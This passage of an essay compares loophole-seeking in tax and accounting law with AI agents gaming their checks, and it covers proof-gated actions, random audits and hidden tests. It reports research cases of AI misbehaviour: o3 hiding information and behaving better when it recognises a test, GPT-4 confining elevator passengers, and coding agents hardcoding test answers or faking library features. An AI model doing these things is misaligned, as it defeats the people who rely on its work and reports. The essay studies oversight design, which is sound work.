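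In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. If it has already committed €1,500, it can't prove that a €600 booking stays within the budget. The Airlock therefore blocks the booking, regardless of whether the agent made a mistake, obeyed a malicious email, or was trying to earn a commission from the hotel.

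For an action *i* in a situation *s*, the agent must prove that

for every *s*′, if *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), then *C*(*s*′).

*D* describes every situation *s*′ that could arise while the tool runs, and *C* means that all the contract's conditions hold. The agent must prove this for every situation consistent with what it can see. It must also show that *D* allows at least one outcome. Otherwise an action that *D* doesn't cover would pass automatically, as with the requirement to sort a list with more than ten items and fewer than five, which any program meets because no such list exists.

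With this design, the refund shop could write the rule it wanted, a contract that limits each customer's total refunds to $500. The agent then couldn't prove that a second $300 payment to the same customer was allowed. The proof checker has no built-in list of things to count, so the rule writer can close a gap by improving the contract without changing the checker, provided the shop's records contain the relevant facts.

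Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold throughout a contract even if the agent is malicious, as long as the Airlock works properly and *D* describes the tools correctly. If a booking site could add a fee that *D* left out, the agent might spend more than €2,000 despite a valid proof. Their implementation uses Lean, so a bug in Lean's kernel could also let through a forbidden payment or send the family's passport details to a stranger. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest independent checkers as one protection. These matter more here than in mathematics, because a theorem can be rechecked after the bug is fixed, but the family can't get its passport details back.

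Some conditions also require judgment. In the travel contract, both sides agree in advance on an AI model and prompt to rate hotels from photographs and reviews. The agent can't ask again for a better rating, because the Airlock records the first one. But the contract guarantees only that the rating is at least 7, not that the family will like the hotel. If many contracts used the same model and prompt, hotels could learn which kinds of photographs get high ratings.

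### Conditions for a safe freeze

A fixed checker has worked best where people could agree on what counted as a mistake. Lean's developers could repair the Collatz bug within an hour because nobody thought a proof of a contradiction should pass. Parliament needed several years and a new statute to deal with orphan subsidiaries, partly because a company that kept one out of its accounts could say it was following the law.

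The agent must also be unable to change what it has to prove or tamper with the result. Ma and colleagues froze the specification, comparator uses a trusted copy of the statement, and the Airlock itself determines what the agent must prove. If the agent had chosen what to prove in any of these cases, a sound kernel would have protected very little.

Rejection also does little harm in these systems. An agent whose proof fails can add the missing steps and try again, so the kernel can be strict. At the refund shop, a strict check delays honest customers, which gives the owner a reason to loosen it. Requiring a proof can also do harm when time is short, for example if a hotel room sells out while the agent looks for one.

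Finally, the rule writer must be able to express the purpose in terms the checker can test. This is easy for a limit on total refunds but hard for a requirement that each refund be "reasonable". The shop could freeze the AI judge that decides what is reasonable, but two honest people might disagree about whether a verdict was an error, and so about whether changing the judge would correct a mistake or set a new policy.

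## Do broad standards close the gaps that rules leave?

Judges in tax cases have dealt with the gaps that rules leave for about a century. Legislatures write detailed rules, and courts or later statutes add a broad standard for people who follow the rules but defeat their purpose. Weisbach wanted standards to back up simple tax rules because a standard can apply to a scheme that nobody foresaw when the law passed.

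### A company that lasted a few days

Nielsen's *Textualism Without Tax Shelters* describes how the American version began. A Mrs. Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, which held shares in Monitor Securities that had risen in value. If United had sold the shares and paid her the proceeds as a dividend, she would have owed income tax on about $133,000. Instead, she created a company called Averill. United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to her. A few days later, she closed Averill and received the Monitor shares. She reported only a capital gain of about $76,000.

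The tax code exempted corporate reorganizations and defined them in detail, and Gregory's steps fit the definition. The first tribunal to hear the case ruled for her, reasoning that such a carefully drafted statute left judges little room for interpretation. Judge Learned Hand reversed that ruling in 1934. He accepted that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, and that her new company, Averill, was real. But he read the statute as covering only reorganizations that serve the business, and this one served only to reduce a shareholder's tax. The Supreme Court upheld his decision in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935).

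American courts developed several overlapping tests from this decision. Other countries passed general anti-avoidance rules, which are statutes that cancel the tax benefits of any avoidance scheme. New Zealand's 1879 rule was probably the first, according to Prebble and Prebble in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach…*.

| Test | Question for the court |
|---|---|
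| Business purpose (US) | Did the transaction have any purpose apart from its tax results? |
| Step transaction (US) | Were formally separate steps really parts of one transaction? |
| Economic substance (US, section 7701(o)) | Leaving federal income tax aside, did the deal meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and did the taxpayer have a substantial purpose for it? |
| *Ramsay* (UK, 1981) | Taken together, did a series of transactions have any economic purpose other than avoiding tax? |
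| New Zealand's rule of 1976 | Was avoiding tax a purpose or effect of the arrangement, and more than an incidental one? |
| Germany's rule | Did the taxpayer get around the tax law by abusing legal forms? |

*Knetsch v. United States* (1960) involved the kind of deal that the economic substance test is meant to catch. Knetsch borrowed $4 million from an insurance company at 3.5% interest and used it to buy the same company's annuity bonds, which paid 2.5%. Each year he owed $140,000 in interest and earned $100,000, so he lost $40,000. But he expected to deduct the interest immediately, which would save him $112,000 a year at his tax rate of about 80%. The tax on his earnings might not fall due for 30 years. The Supreme Court refused the deduction because the loan was a sham. Congress had already banned such deductions, but only for annuities bought after March 1, 1954, so the standard covered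 older deals that the new rule had missed.

Congress wrote the economic substance test into the tax code in 2010. The test applies only to transactions for which the doctrine is "relevant", and Congress left the courts to decide which those are. Some limit is necessary, because the test could otherwise deny tax benefits that Congress intended. For example, people may give to charity in December rather than January only for the tax deduction, but Congress wanted to encourage the gift.

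### What advisers learned from *Ramsay*

The British scheme in *Ramsay* began with two loans at 11% interest. One rate then rose to 22% and the other fell to zero, so the first loan gained value as the second lost it. After a chain of sales, repayments and liquidations, the taxpayer was in much the same position as before but had a loss it could use to reduce its taxes. The House of Lords considered the chain as a whole and disallowed the loss.

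The judges remarked that the deals had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". McBarnet found in her interviews that advisers treated both remarks as instructions. They gave later schemes a business purpose and recorded it carefully in meeting minutes. They also spread the steps over a longer period, with gaps and contingencies between them.

A court that applies a standard normally has to explain its decision, and tax advisers learn something about where the standard stops from each explanation, even when the government wins. Withholding the reasons would give advisers less to learn from, but honest taxpayers also rely on published reasons to work out what they owe.

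Officials also narrowed the new doctrine. The Inland Revenue negotiated limits on when it would use *Ramsay* with lawyers' and accountants' professional bodies. It also told tax inspectors not to invoke the case without central approval, because a badly chosen dispute might lead a court to restrict the doctrine.

### When judges won't use the standard

Seven years after *Ramsay*, the House of Lords considered a scheme much like the shop's split refunds. A tax on development gains applied only if the gain on a sale was above £50,000. Bowater, a property company, first sold a one-fifth share of some undivided land to each of five sister companies for £36,000. Each then sold its share to the real buyer for £50,000. Together they gained £70,000, but each company's gain was only £14,000, well below the threshold. The judges treated the five sales as genuine, and Bowater escaped the tax. Prebble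 and Prebble think a New Zealand court would probably have ruled the other way.

American courts have been uneven as well. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), a savings association swapped mortgages that had lost value for nearly identical ones. Its economic position didn't change, and it reported no loss in its accounts, but the Supreme Court let it claim a $2.4 million tax loss. In *Summa Holdings* (2017), a federal appeals court let a family move company profits into retirement accounts by combining two largely unrelated parts of the tax code. The court accepted that Congress may not have intended the result, but it objected to officials relabeling lawful transactions and wrote that "allegations of tax avoidance begin to look like efforts at text avoidance".

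Australia is the clearest example of how much depends on the judge. It had a general anti-avoidance rule much like New Zealand's, but Sir Garfield Barwick, chief justice until 1981, believed that Parliament must state people's tax obligations with complete clarity. Under Barwick, the tax office seldom won a case with the rule. In one case, a university student named Cridland bought an interest in a farming trust that paid him one dollar a year. Farmers could average their income over several years because harvests vary, and the law counted anyone with a little farm income as a farmer. The High Court let Cridland spread his later salary back over the years when he had earned almost nothing, and so pay tax at lower rates.

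Parliament replaced the rule in 1981 with a much longer one. Prebble and Prebble suggest that this may not have been necessary, because the court began to enforce the old rule again after Barwick retired. His retirement had in effect changed the checker, while the rule's wording stayed the same.

### A principle for company accounts

After the orphan subsidiary, British regulators tried to base accounting rules on broad principles. The most ambitious standard, FRS 5, required companies to report the substance of their transactions and not just the legal form. It took nine years and four drafts because critics called it too vague to use. They also asked for guidance, so the final version included detailed examples, which some readers then treated as rules.

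A new body, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, began enforcing the accounting rules in 1991. Its second broad power came from company law, which required accounts to give "a true and fair view" and required directors to depart from a specific rule if following it would produce a misleading picture. The panel announced that it would use this requirement against companies that complied only technically.

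By 2001 the panel had never done so. It had used FRS 5 once, against a small company, and had taken no case to court. It mostly examined companies that had departed from the detailed rules, and tended to make them comply even when there was strong opinion that the resulting accounts would not be true and fair. The panel therefore encouraged the literal compliance it was supposed to prevent.

McBarnet thinks the panel held back partly because it feared losing. One regulator told her and Whelan that "a daft judge can kill a standard". The panel's chairman also considered its powers "draconian", and some on the panel worried about overriding what Parliament had chosen to write into law.

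Companies also argued that they met the true-and-fair requirement by describing the real position in the notes to the accounts, while the figures followed the literal rules. But banks and investors calculate a company's debt ratios from the figures, so the notes did little to offset the effect of following the rules literally.

### Do standards deter avoidance?

An unused power may still deter people. David Tweedie, who chaired the board that wrote FRS 5, compared his organization to a cross-eyed javelin thrower who may not win but keeps the crowd nervous. A finance director who can't predict which accounting treatments will be challenged may avoid borderline ones. The effect probably fades if the power goes unused for years.

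The economist John Quiggin credits a combination of three measures with ending a flourishing tax avoidance industry in Australia: a general anti-avoidance rule, laws that retroactively reversed the High Court's decisions, and a requirement that courts interpret statutes in line with what the government had said when introducing them. His account, in a comment on Bertram's blog post *Badminton, taxes, regulation …. and the people's justice* (2012), is one informed person's recollection. It doesn't separate the effect of the anti-avoidance rule, which is the broad standard here, from that of the other two measures. The industry also partly recovered, and by 2001 the tax office was fighting a new wave of artificial investment schemes.

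Prebble and Prebble report that most countries with such rules find them reasonably effective. That is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of the schemes people were too nervous to try.

A standard can guide people only if they can roughly predict how judges will apply it. In *Corporate Shams*, Blank and Staudt (2012) used the record of court decisions to test the common complaint that nobody can. They examined 919 tax cases that the US Supreme Court decided between 1909 and 2011, and read the government's briefs in the 364 that concerned corporate tax. In 137 of those, the government accused a company of abusing the law. It won more than 60% of these abuse cases, although after the Second World War it was about 18 percentage points less likely to win them than other tax cases.

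Blank and Staudt then built a statistical model that estimated the government's chance of winning each case from features of the dispute and the period.

| Government's estimated chance of winning | Cases | Share it actually won |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 6 | 16% |
| 25% to 50% | 39 | 33% |
| 50% to 75% | 45 | 76% |
| Above 75% | 47 | 87% |

The decisions were clearly not random, but Blank and Staudt tested their model mostly on the same cases they had used to build it. New cases would probably be harder to predict.

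The features that mattered would also surprise a reader of the doctrine. The government won 77% of the cases in which a company had asked for a refund and 80% of those with accounting irregularities, such as reporting different figures to investors and to the tax office. It also did better when the country was spending more on defense. But accusing a company of having no business purpose made no statistically reliable difference, even though business purpose is the central question in *Gregory*.

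If this pattern is real, tax advisers could exploit it. Blank and Staudt discuss how corporate lawyers might do so, for example when planning a transaction. A company could design a scheme that never requires it to claim a refund but is just as artificial. Advisers can plan around a predictable standard much as they plan around a precise rule.

### Uncertainty, discretion and hindsight

Many lawyers object to general anti-avoidance rules, arguing that people can't obey a law if they can't tell what it requires. Prebble and Prebble take this objection seriously enough to compare such rules with a decree that the Free City of Danzig passed in 1935 to match Nazi criminal law. The decree made any act punishable if it deserved a penalty according to "sound popular feeling". Every law has some doubtful cases, but an anti-avoidance rule may cover only doubtful cases, because legislators pass it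 for schemes they can't describe in advance.

The usual practical worry is that honest businesses will give up sensible plans for fear of a general rule against tax avoidance. Prebble and Prebble report that one of them often asked tax professionals at meetings for an example and never got one. This is weak evidence, since an adviser may not remember or want to discuss an abandoned plan, but it suggests that the problem isn't common. Prebble and Prebble also say that in every reported case they know of, the authorities used the rule against something an informed outsider would have recognized as avoidance. They argue that people caught by these rules almost always knew they were doing aggressive tax planning.

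The main defense of broad standards is that more detailed rules would give avoiders more provisions to exploit. Other taxpayers have to make up the revenue lost to avoidance, which also distorts investment. In *Peterson*, a case from New Zealand, promoters of a film told investors that it cost, say, $2,000 when it really cost $1,000. The investors supposedly borrowed the other $1,000 and had to repay it only if the film succeeded. They could then deduct $2,000 after spending $1,000, which made the investment worthwhile even if the film failed.

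The philosopher and economist Friedrich Hayek would not have accepted a defense that weighs costs and benefits in this way. He thought a commitment to predictable law is valuable because it holds even when breaking it would be convenient. Prebble and Prebble reply that avoiders rely on the law's formality to defeat its policy, so they have little basis for complaining when a legislature stops them. Prebble and Prebble would not extend this reasoning to criminal law, where a mistake about what the law covers can send someone to prison.

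Official discretion is a separate problem. Some general rules let the tax authority tax an imaginary transaction instead of the one that took place. New Zealand's tax commissioner also issues private rulings on whether a planned deal counts as avoidance. These rulings are unpublished, but some specialists hear about them, so a few advisers know much more than the rest about what the commissioner allows. Bertram, who supports giving enforcers discretion, thinks the best protection is that voters can hold them to account and remove them. Publishing the rulings would make the system fairer, but it would also help every adviser work out where the standard's limits are.

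A general anti-avoidance rule gives taxpayers some warning because, unlike a backdated statute, it is already in force when they act. Critics call it retroactive because a court decides only afterwards that a scheme doesn't work. Quiggin argues that even Australia's backdated laws made taxes more certain, because people could rely on what Parliament had evidently meant instead of guessing which technical error a court might find next.

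### AI judges and the same rule

AI developers also use broad standards. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles in plain English, such as a preference for answers that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". An AI model criticizes and rewrites answers according to these principles, and developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the checker is an AI model that compares pairs of answers and judges which fits a principle better. Its judgments supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

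*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different judges read such principles in the same way. The study turned each of 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models into a requirement. Five openly available models from three developers then judged whether the AI's answers in 1,000 real conversations met each requirement.

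On 20 of the 56 principles, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85% for two principles, one requiring answers to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment and the other requiring them to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit". Both are hard to apply to an ordinary request such as fixing a spreadsheet.

These figures make the judges look further apart than they may be, because a single dissenter is enough to break a consensus. Suppose each of five judges independently departs from the usual answer 13% of the time. All five will then agree in only about half of the cases, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. He and colleagues therefore also used a finer measure, entropy:

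*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of judges who give each verdict. A unanimous verdict scores 0, a four-to-one split 0.72 and a three-to-two split 0.97.

The first remedy was to tell all five judges to use the same method of interpretation, chosen from 12 based on legal practice. One method, for example, was to read the words narrowly, and another was to read them broadly in light of their purpose. On the five most disputed principles, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method. Many methods helped with a principle about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

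The second remedy was to rewrite the principle. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording, using the 12 methods in turn. He and colleagues kept the wordings that produced the least disagreement. Small edits were enough to bring it close to zero:

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 → 0.033 |
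| Respect everyone's privacy, property rights and so on | Do not infringe upon anyone's privacy, property rights and so on | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone torture, slavery or cruelty | 0.265 → 0.027 |

The third revision made the rule less demanding. A cake recipe doesn't promote torture, so everyone can agree that it meets the new requirement, but it doesn't oppose torture either. He and colleagues recognize that the two wordings demand different things. The rewriting process rewarded agreement, and asking for less is an easy way to get it. Rule writers do the same when they include only what a checker can enforce. The researchers tried to prevent this by penalizing large edits in one version of the process and by asking seven people whether the meaning had changed. They acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee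 that a rule matches its author's intent.

The rewriting experiment also used one model with 12 sets of instructions, so it doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wording. The judges were fairly small, and stronger ones might agree more often. Nobody in the experiment was trying to fool them. An agent in training would have to satisfy only one judge's reading, even if four others would object. A developer who replaces the judge with a newer model may change what a principle means in practice without editing its text, as happened in Australia when Barwick retired.

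### Attitudes and reasons

McBarnet concludes that no change in the law will be enough to end creative compliance. Even the broadest power has to be put into words, and people who treat law as raw material will look for ways around those words too. She wants taxpayers and their advisers to judge compliance by the policy behind a law. When she wrote, the Australian and British tax authorities were trying to change attitudes by linking tax to good citizenship and public services. McBarnet thought this fell short because tax avoiders already claim to obey the law, so an appeal has to ask explicitly for compliance with its spirit. She offers no evidence that such appeals work on companies that save millions by ignoring them.

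AI developers have more influence over an agent's attitude than a tax office has over a company's, because they train the agent. They can teach a model the reasons behind its rules so that it can apply those reasons to cases the rules don't cover. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude consisted mostly of instructions to an AI judge about which answer to prefer. It came with nothing like the debates and committee reports that help courts work out what a legislature meant, as He and colleagues point out. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer, explains the thinking behind most of its guidance, and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions.

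An agent that acts on a purpose can still misjudge what the purpose requires. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 ran an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple who seemed unaware of a deadly virus outbreak asked to go to the lobby. The model locked them in to keep them safe, then let them out after deciding that holding them longer would do more harm than good. A narrow rule about opening the doors would have prevented the confinement.

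In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI taught OpenAI's o3 a short set of principles against deceiving people and trained it to reason about them before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the share of cases in which it secretly withheld or distorted information fell from 13% to 0.4%. The experiment didn't compare the same principles with and without the reasons behind them, so it can't show how much the reasons helped. The trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it recognized this.

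## Does it help to hide or randomise the checks?

If an agent behaves better when it recognizes a test, a rule writer has a reason to hide which tasks are tests. Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, considered a similar idea for taxpayers. Levmore was replying to Weisbach, who had shown how a rare transaction becomes common once a rule taxes it too lightly. Levmore described the government as having a first-mover disadvantage, because it publishes a rule and taxpayers then design their transactions around it.

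If the government wrote its rules after seeing what people had done, the disadvantage would only move to taxpayers. The government could choose whichever rule raised the most money, and people might give up sensible transactions for fear of how they would be taxed. Levmore therefore suggested "double blind" rules, which the government settles in advance but keeps partly secret until people have acted, so neither side can adapt to the other.

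Levmore's example is the favorable tax treatment of gains on assets held for long enough. The government would announce that the required period was somewhere between three months and five years, and reveal the exact period only after the tax year ended. Levmore kept the upper limit as a safe harbor, so an investor who needs certainty can hold the asset for five years.

People between the two limits have a harder choice. Suppose qualifying would save an investor $10,000, and the required holding period is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 60 months. Each month of waiting after the third then raises the chance of qualifying by 1/57, which is worth about $175. An investor who loses $100 for each month of delay should wait the full five years, while one who loses $200 should sell at once. If the government had published a line at one year, both would have waited exactly a year. Keeping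 the line secret stops people from planning around it, but it also leads the first investor to wait four years longer than necessary and the second to sell without qualifying.

The line would stay secret only until the government revealed it, so the government would have to set a new one every year. If the lines tended to fall near 12 months, advisers would soon plan for that. Levmore suggested experimenting with the idea and didn't claim to have shown that it would work. He added that if withholding information turns out to do more harm than good, perhaps taxpayers' adaptation is "annoying but not terribly inefficient".

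### Paying for one of two tasks at random

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when the benefits of this kind of uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks. They trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the exam would cover.

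In their model, an employer wants an agent to work on two tasks. One task is cheaper for the agent, and only the agent knows which. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the efforts on the two tasks, the agent's cost is either

½(*e*₁ + λ*e*₂)² or ½(λ*e*₁ + *e*₂)²,

where λ is greater than 1 and measures how much more the harder task costs. If the employer pays the same rate for both, the agent works only on the cheaper one. Extra pay for the harder task would correct this, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of contracts can't bring both types of agent to work on both tasks, because a contract that pays extra for the second task appeals most to an agent who finds the second task easy.

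The employer can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task counts for more. Suppose the winning task pays $10 a unit and the other pays nothing. An agent who does ten units of one task gets either $100 or nothing, while an agent who does five of each gets $50 for certain. The average is the same, so an agent who dislikes risk will put some effort into the harder task to make the pay safer. As long as the agent does some of both, the difference between the two efforts in this all-or-nothing version is

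ln λ / (*r*β),

where *r* is the agent's aversion to risk and β is the pay rate. An agent who is twice as averse to risk leaves half the difference.

The agent usually still bears some risk from the coin toss, and the employer loses the chance to average out errors in measuring the two tasks. Agents won't accept a riskier job without higher pay, so secrecy raises the employer's wage bill. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent contract is better if the employer knows which task takes the agent less effort, if the agent minds risk too little to work on both tasks, or if balanced work matters too little to the employer.

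When the employer does value balance highly, the coin toss works better than a transparent contract if the agent only slightly prefers one task, if the agent strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are accurate, or if errors in the two measurements tend to move together. These comparisons cover only contracts in which pay rises in a straight line with measured output. A more elaborate transparent contract could in theory do better, but it would be hard to explain to the agent.

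The dependence on risk aversion matters for AI because ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an agent toward the highest average score, and to such an agent, a coin toss between two pay rates is the same as a fixed rate halfway between them. Bentham's exam also has an advantage that doesn't depend on risk aversion. A three-hour exam can't cover a whole syllabus, but if the examiner picks topics at random, a candidate's average mark depends on how much of the syllabus they have learned.

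### Auditing at random

Tax offices use the same principle, since they can't examine every return. Suppose a taxpayer owes $100 and can avoid it by leaving some income off the return. If the tax office audits the return, the taxpayer must pay the $100 and a $300 fine on top. Someone who evades therefore pays $400 if audited and nothing otherwise. With an audit chance of 25%, evasion costs $100 on average, the same as honesty. For a tax *T* and a fine *F*, the chance that makes the two equal is

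*p* = *T* / (*T* + *F*).

If the chance of being checked is any higher, a taxpayer who cares only about the average cost does better to pay. One who dislikes risk will pay even if the chance is somewhat lower. The office can publish the whole procedure, including the odds, and keep it the same for decades. Knowing the procedure doesn't help an evader, because nobody can predict which returns will be drawn.

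The refund shop could keep its simple program and have a human read the full refund records of randomly chosen customers. The human would notice the split payments that the program misses. If the shop can review only one customer in ten, the formula requires a penalty of nine times the agent's gain, on top of taking the gain back. This works on an AI agent that learns from its average score, because the penalty lowers that average. But a penalty that large also does more harm to an honest agent when the reviewer makes a mistake.

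The calculation assumes that an audit always finds the truth. If auditors spot a scheme only half the time, the office has to audit half of the returns to get the same effect. If they never spot it, random selection achieves nothing, because it only hides which returns they will examine, not what they overlook. Creative compliance usually brings no fine when it fails, in which case *F* is zero and the formula gives an audit rate of 100%.

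### Would the tax office carry out its threat?

Audits cost money, so a tax office has little reason to keep auditing once the threat of audits has made everyone honest. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) therefore treats the tax office as a player with its own incentives. In the model, taxpayers have either high or low incomes. Some always report honestly, and the rest cheat if they expect to gain from it. When someone reports a low income, the office decides whether to audit the report, aiming to raise as much revenue as possible after costs.

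Suppose low earners owe nothing, high earners owe $100, the fine is still $300 and an audit costs $40. Auditing a false report brings in $400, so audits cover their cost only if more than 10% of low-income reports are false. If fewer are false, the office stops auditing and cheating rises. If more are false, the office audits them all and cheating stops. Neither side gains by changing what it does when 10% of the reports are false and the office audits 25% of them.

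| | Low-income reports audited | Low-income reports that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $300, audit cost of $40 | 25% | 10% |
| Fine of $700, audit cost of $40 | 12.5% | 5% |
| Fine of $300, audit cost of $80 | 25% | 20% |

A higher fine reduces cheating but also leads the office to audit less. When audits become more expensive, cheating rises until the average audit brings in enough to cover the extra cost.

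The office could keep more money after audit costs if it could commit to an audit rate in advance. Suppose there are 900 low earners and 200 high earners who would all cheat if they gained by it. At the balance point, 100 of the high earners cheat, and the office has $10,000 left after paying for its audits. If taxpayers believed that it would audit 26% of low-income reports, none of them would gain by cheating. The office would collect $20,000 and spend $9,360 on 234 audits, leaving $10,640. But those audits would find nothing, so the office could save the $9,360 by skipping them without telling anyone. Taxpayers can work this out too, and Graetz and colleagues call such announcements "empty threats". A fixed enforcement contract would make the threat believable, which is an advantage of committing to a checker.

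The office should promise to audit a fixed share of reports rather than a fixed number. Suppose it can afford 250 audits. If nobody cheats, there are 900 low-income reports and each has a 28% chance of an audit, which is enough to deter cheating. If all 200 high earners cheat, there are 1,100 low-income reports and the chance falls to 23%, so cheating pays. The same budget can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on whether high earners expect each other to cheat.

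Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied this reasoning to a pair of AI agents, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that may challenge the answers. The audit chance at which their solver is indifferent has the same form as in the tax game:

gain from misbehaving / (reward for a good answer − reward for a caught bad one).

With a gain of 100 and a difference of 400 between the two rewards, it is again 25%. Stronger penalties again give the auditor less reason to check. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents which learn gradually won't generally settle at the balance point, so they propose changing the rewards during training to keep the solver honest without constant audits.

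In one experiment, a small language model wrote code or declined to answer, and another tried to write a test that would expose a bug. After each round, a program chose one of eight sets of rewards for the two models. The share of responses that were wrong solutions fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on held-out tasks, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. The researchers ran each version only once. On a separate set of coding tasks, the model trained with changing rewards also gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a simple fixed reward, but it solved fewer tasks because it declined to answer more often. The experiment didn't test random audits, so it doesn't show how well they would work on AI agents.

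There is some evidence that AI agents cheat less when they expect to be checked. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that telling one model its work would be reviewed or recorded cut its cheating from 22 of 60 impossible coding tasks to between 6 and 8, without reducing its honest successes.

### Tests that coding agents can't see

Developers who use AI agents to write large programs often rely on automated tests because nobody has time to read all the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such tests can mislead. Its 30 tasks range from a small tool for reading data files (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. The researchers then run held-out tests on the finished program.

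The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a correct program passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_held-out,

where each *s* is the share of tests that the program passes.

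Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to grow with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, where only a tenth of runs have a larger gap, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size explains only a modest part of the variation, because some large programs are easier to divide into separate parts than some small ones.

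In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and had its "compiler" look up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

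Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, but some of it probably reflects ordinary failure on harder tests. When they let agents see tests of combined features as well, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points.

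In *SpecBench*, the hidden tests revealed failures that the visible tests missed, but they couldn't deter the agents, which gained nothing by passing them. The paper is therefore good evidence for using hidden tests to measure work, but it doesn't show how agents would behave if their rewards depended on those tests.

### When the agent sees only the results

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what happens when a coding agent can run tests but can't read them. Working at Microsoft, they gave two commercial agents a working data table for web pages. Each agent had to rebuild it in a different programming framework as a library, a set of parts that other programmers could reuse. The researchers had 222 tests of how the table behaved. In some runs, the agent could run these tests as it worked and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

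| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed (of 222) | Runs with a requested part missing or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Could run them, with a warning that they were an aid and not the goal | 6 | 161–222 | 2 |
| Could run them, without the warning | 6 | 221–222 | 5 |

The run that scored 161 was the only one in which an agent had access to the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them at least one of the library's four main parts was missing or did nothing. The tests had to run on a demonstration page, since a library does nothing until a program uses it, and the agents had written the required behavior directly into that page.

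To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and repeated the tests. In one run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In another run with the same score, 12 of the 29 failed.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz distinguish this from reward hacking because the tests were accurate and a correct library would pass them all. But the tests also accepted a demonstration page without a working library, and hiding the test code didn't change that. The study covers 18 runs on one task, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

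Agents without the tests always delivered a real library, but it lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviors. They had written simpler tests of their own, which didn't cover clicking or dragging. The test results had therefore been useful guidance as well as a target.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. It gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored performance on the original tasks, but agents could still cheat by writing code that handled the tested cases as special cases.

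### How secrets wear out

An agent learns something about a secret check each time it sees the verdict. Suppose the refund shop's secret limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. An agent can find it with ten requests by trying the middle of the remaining range each time, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Changing the limit at random for every request would prevent this, but an agent that splits every payment into small refunds doesn't need to know the limit.

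Test results reveal more. One agent in the Microsoft study ran the tests 114 times, and each full run could return 222 separate verdicts. Held-out tests also become less reliable if developers use them to choose what to keep. A developer who rejects programs until one passes is also selecting for faults that the held-out tests miss, even if no agent ever sees those tests. Hiding the checks doesn't help if the agent can read the verifier's code.

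Some people also learn what the hidden checks are before others do. An adviser with many clients, for example, can compare more verdicts than a person who files one tax return.

A random draw stays effective longer because past draws don't help anyone predict the next one. But agents can still learn how the selected cases are checked. If auditors always start with travel expenses and rarely get as far as loans between relatives, people who have been through an audit will tell others.

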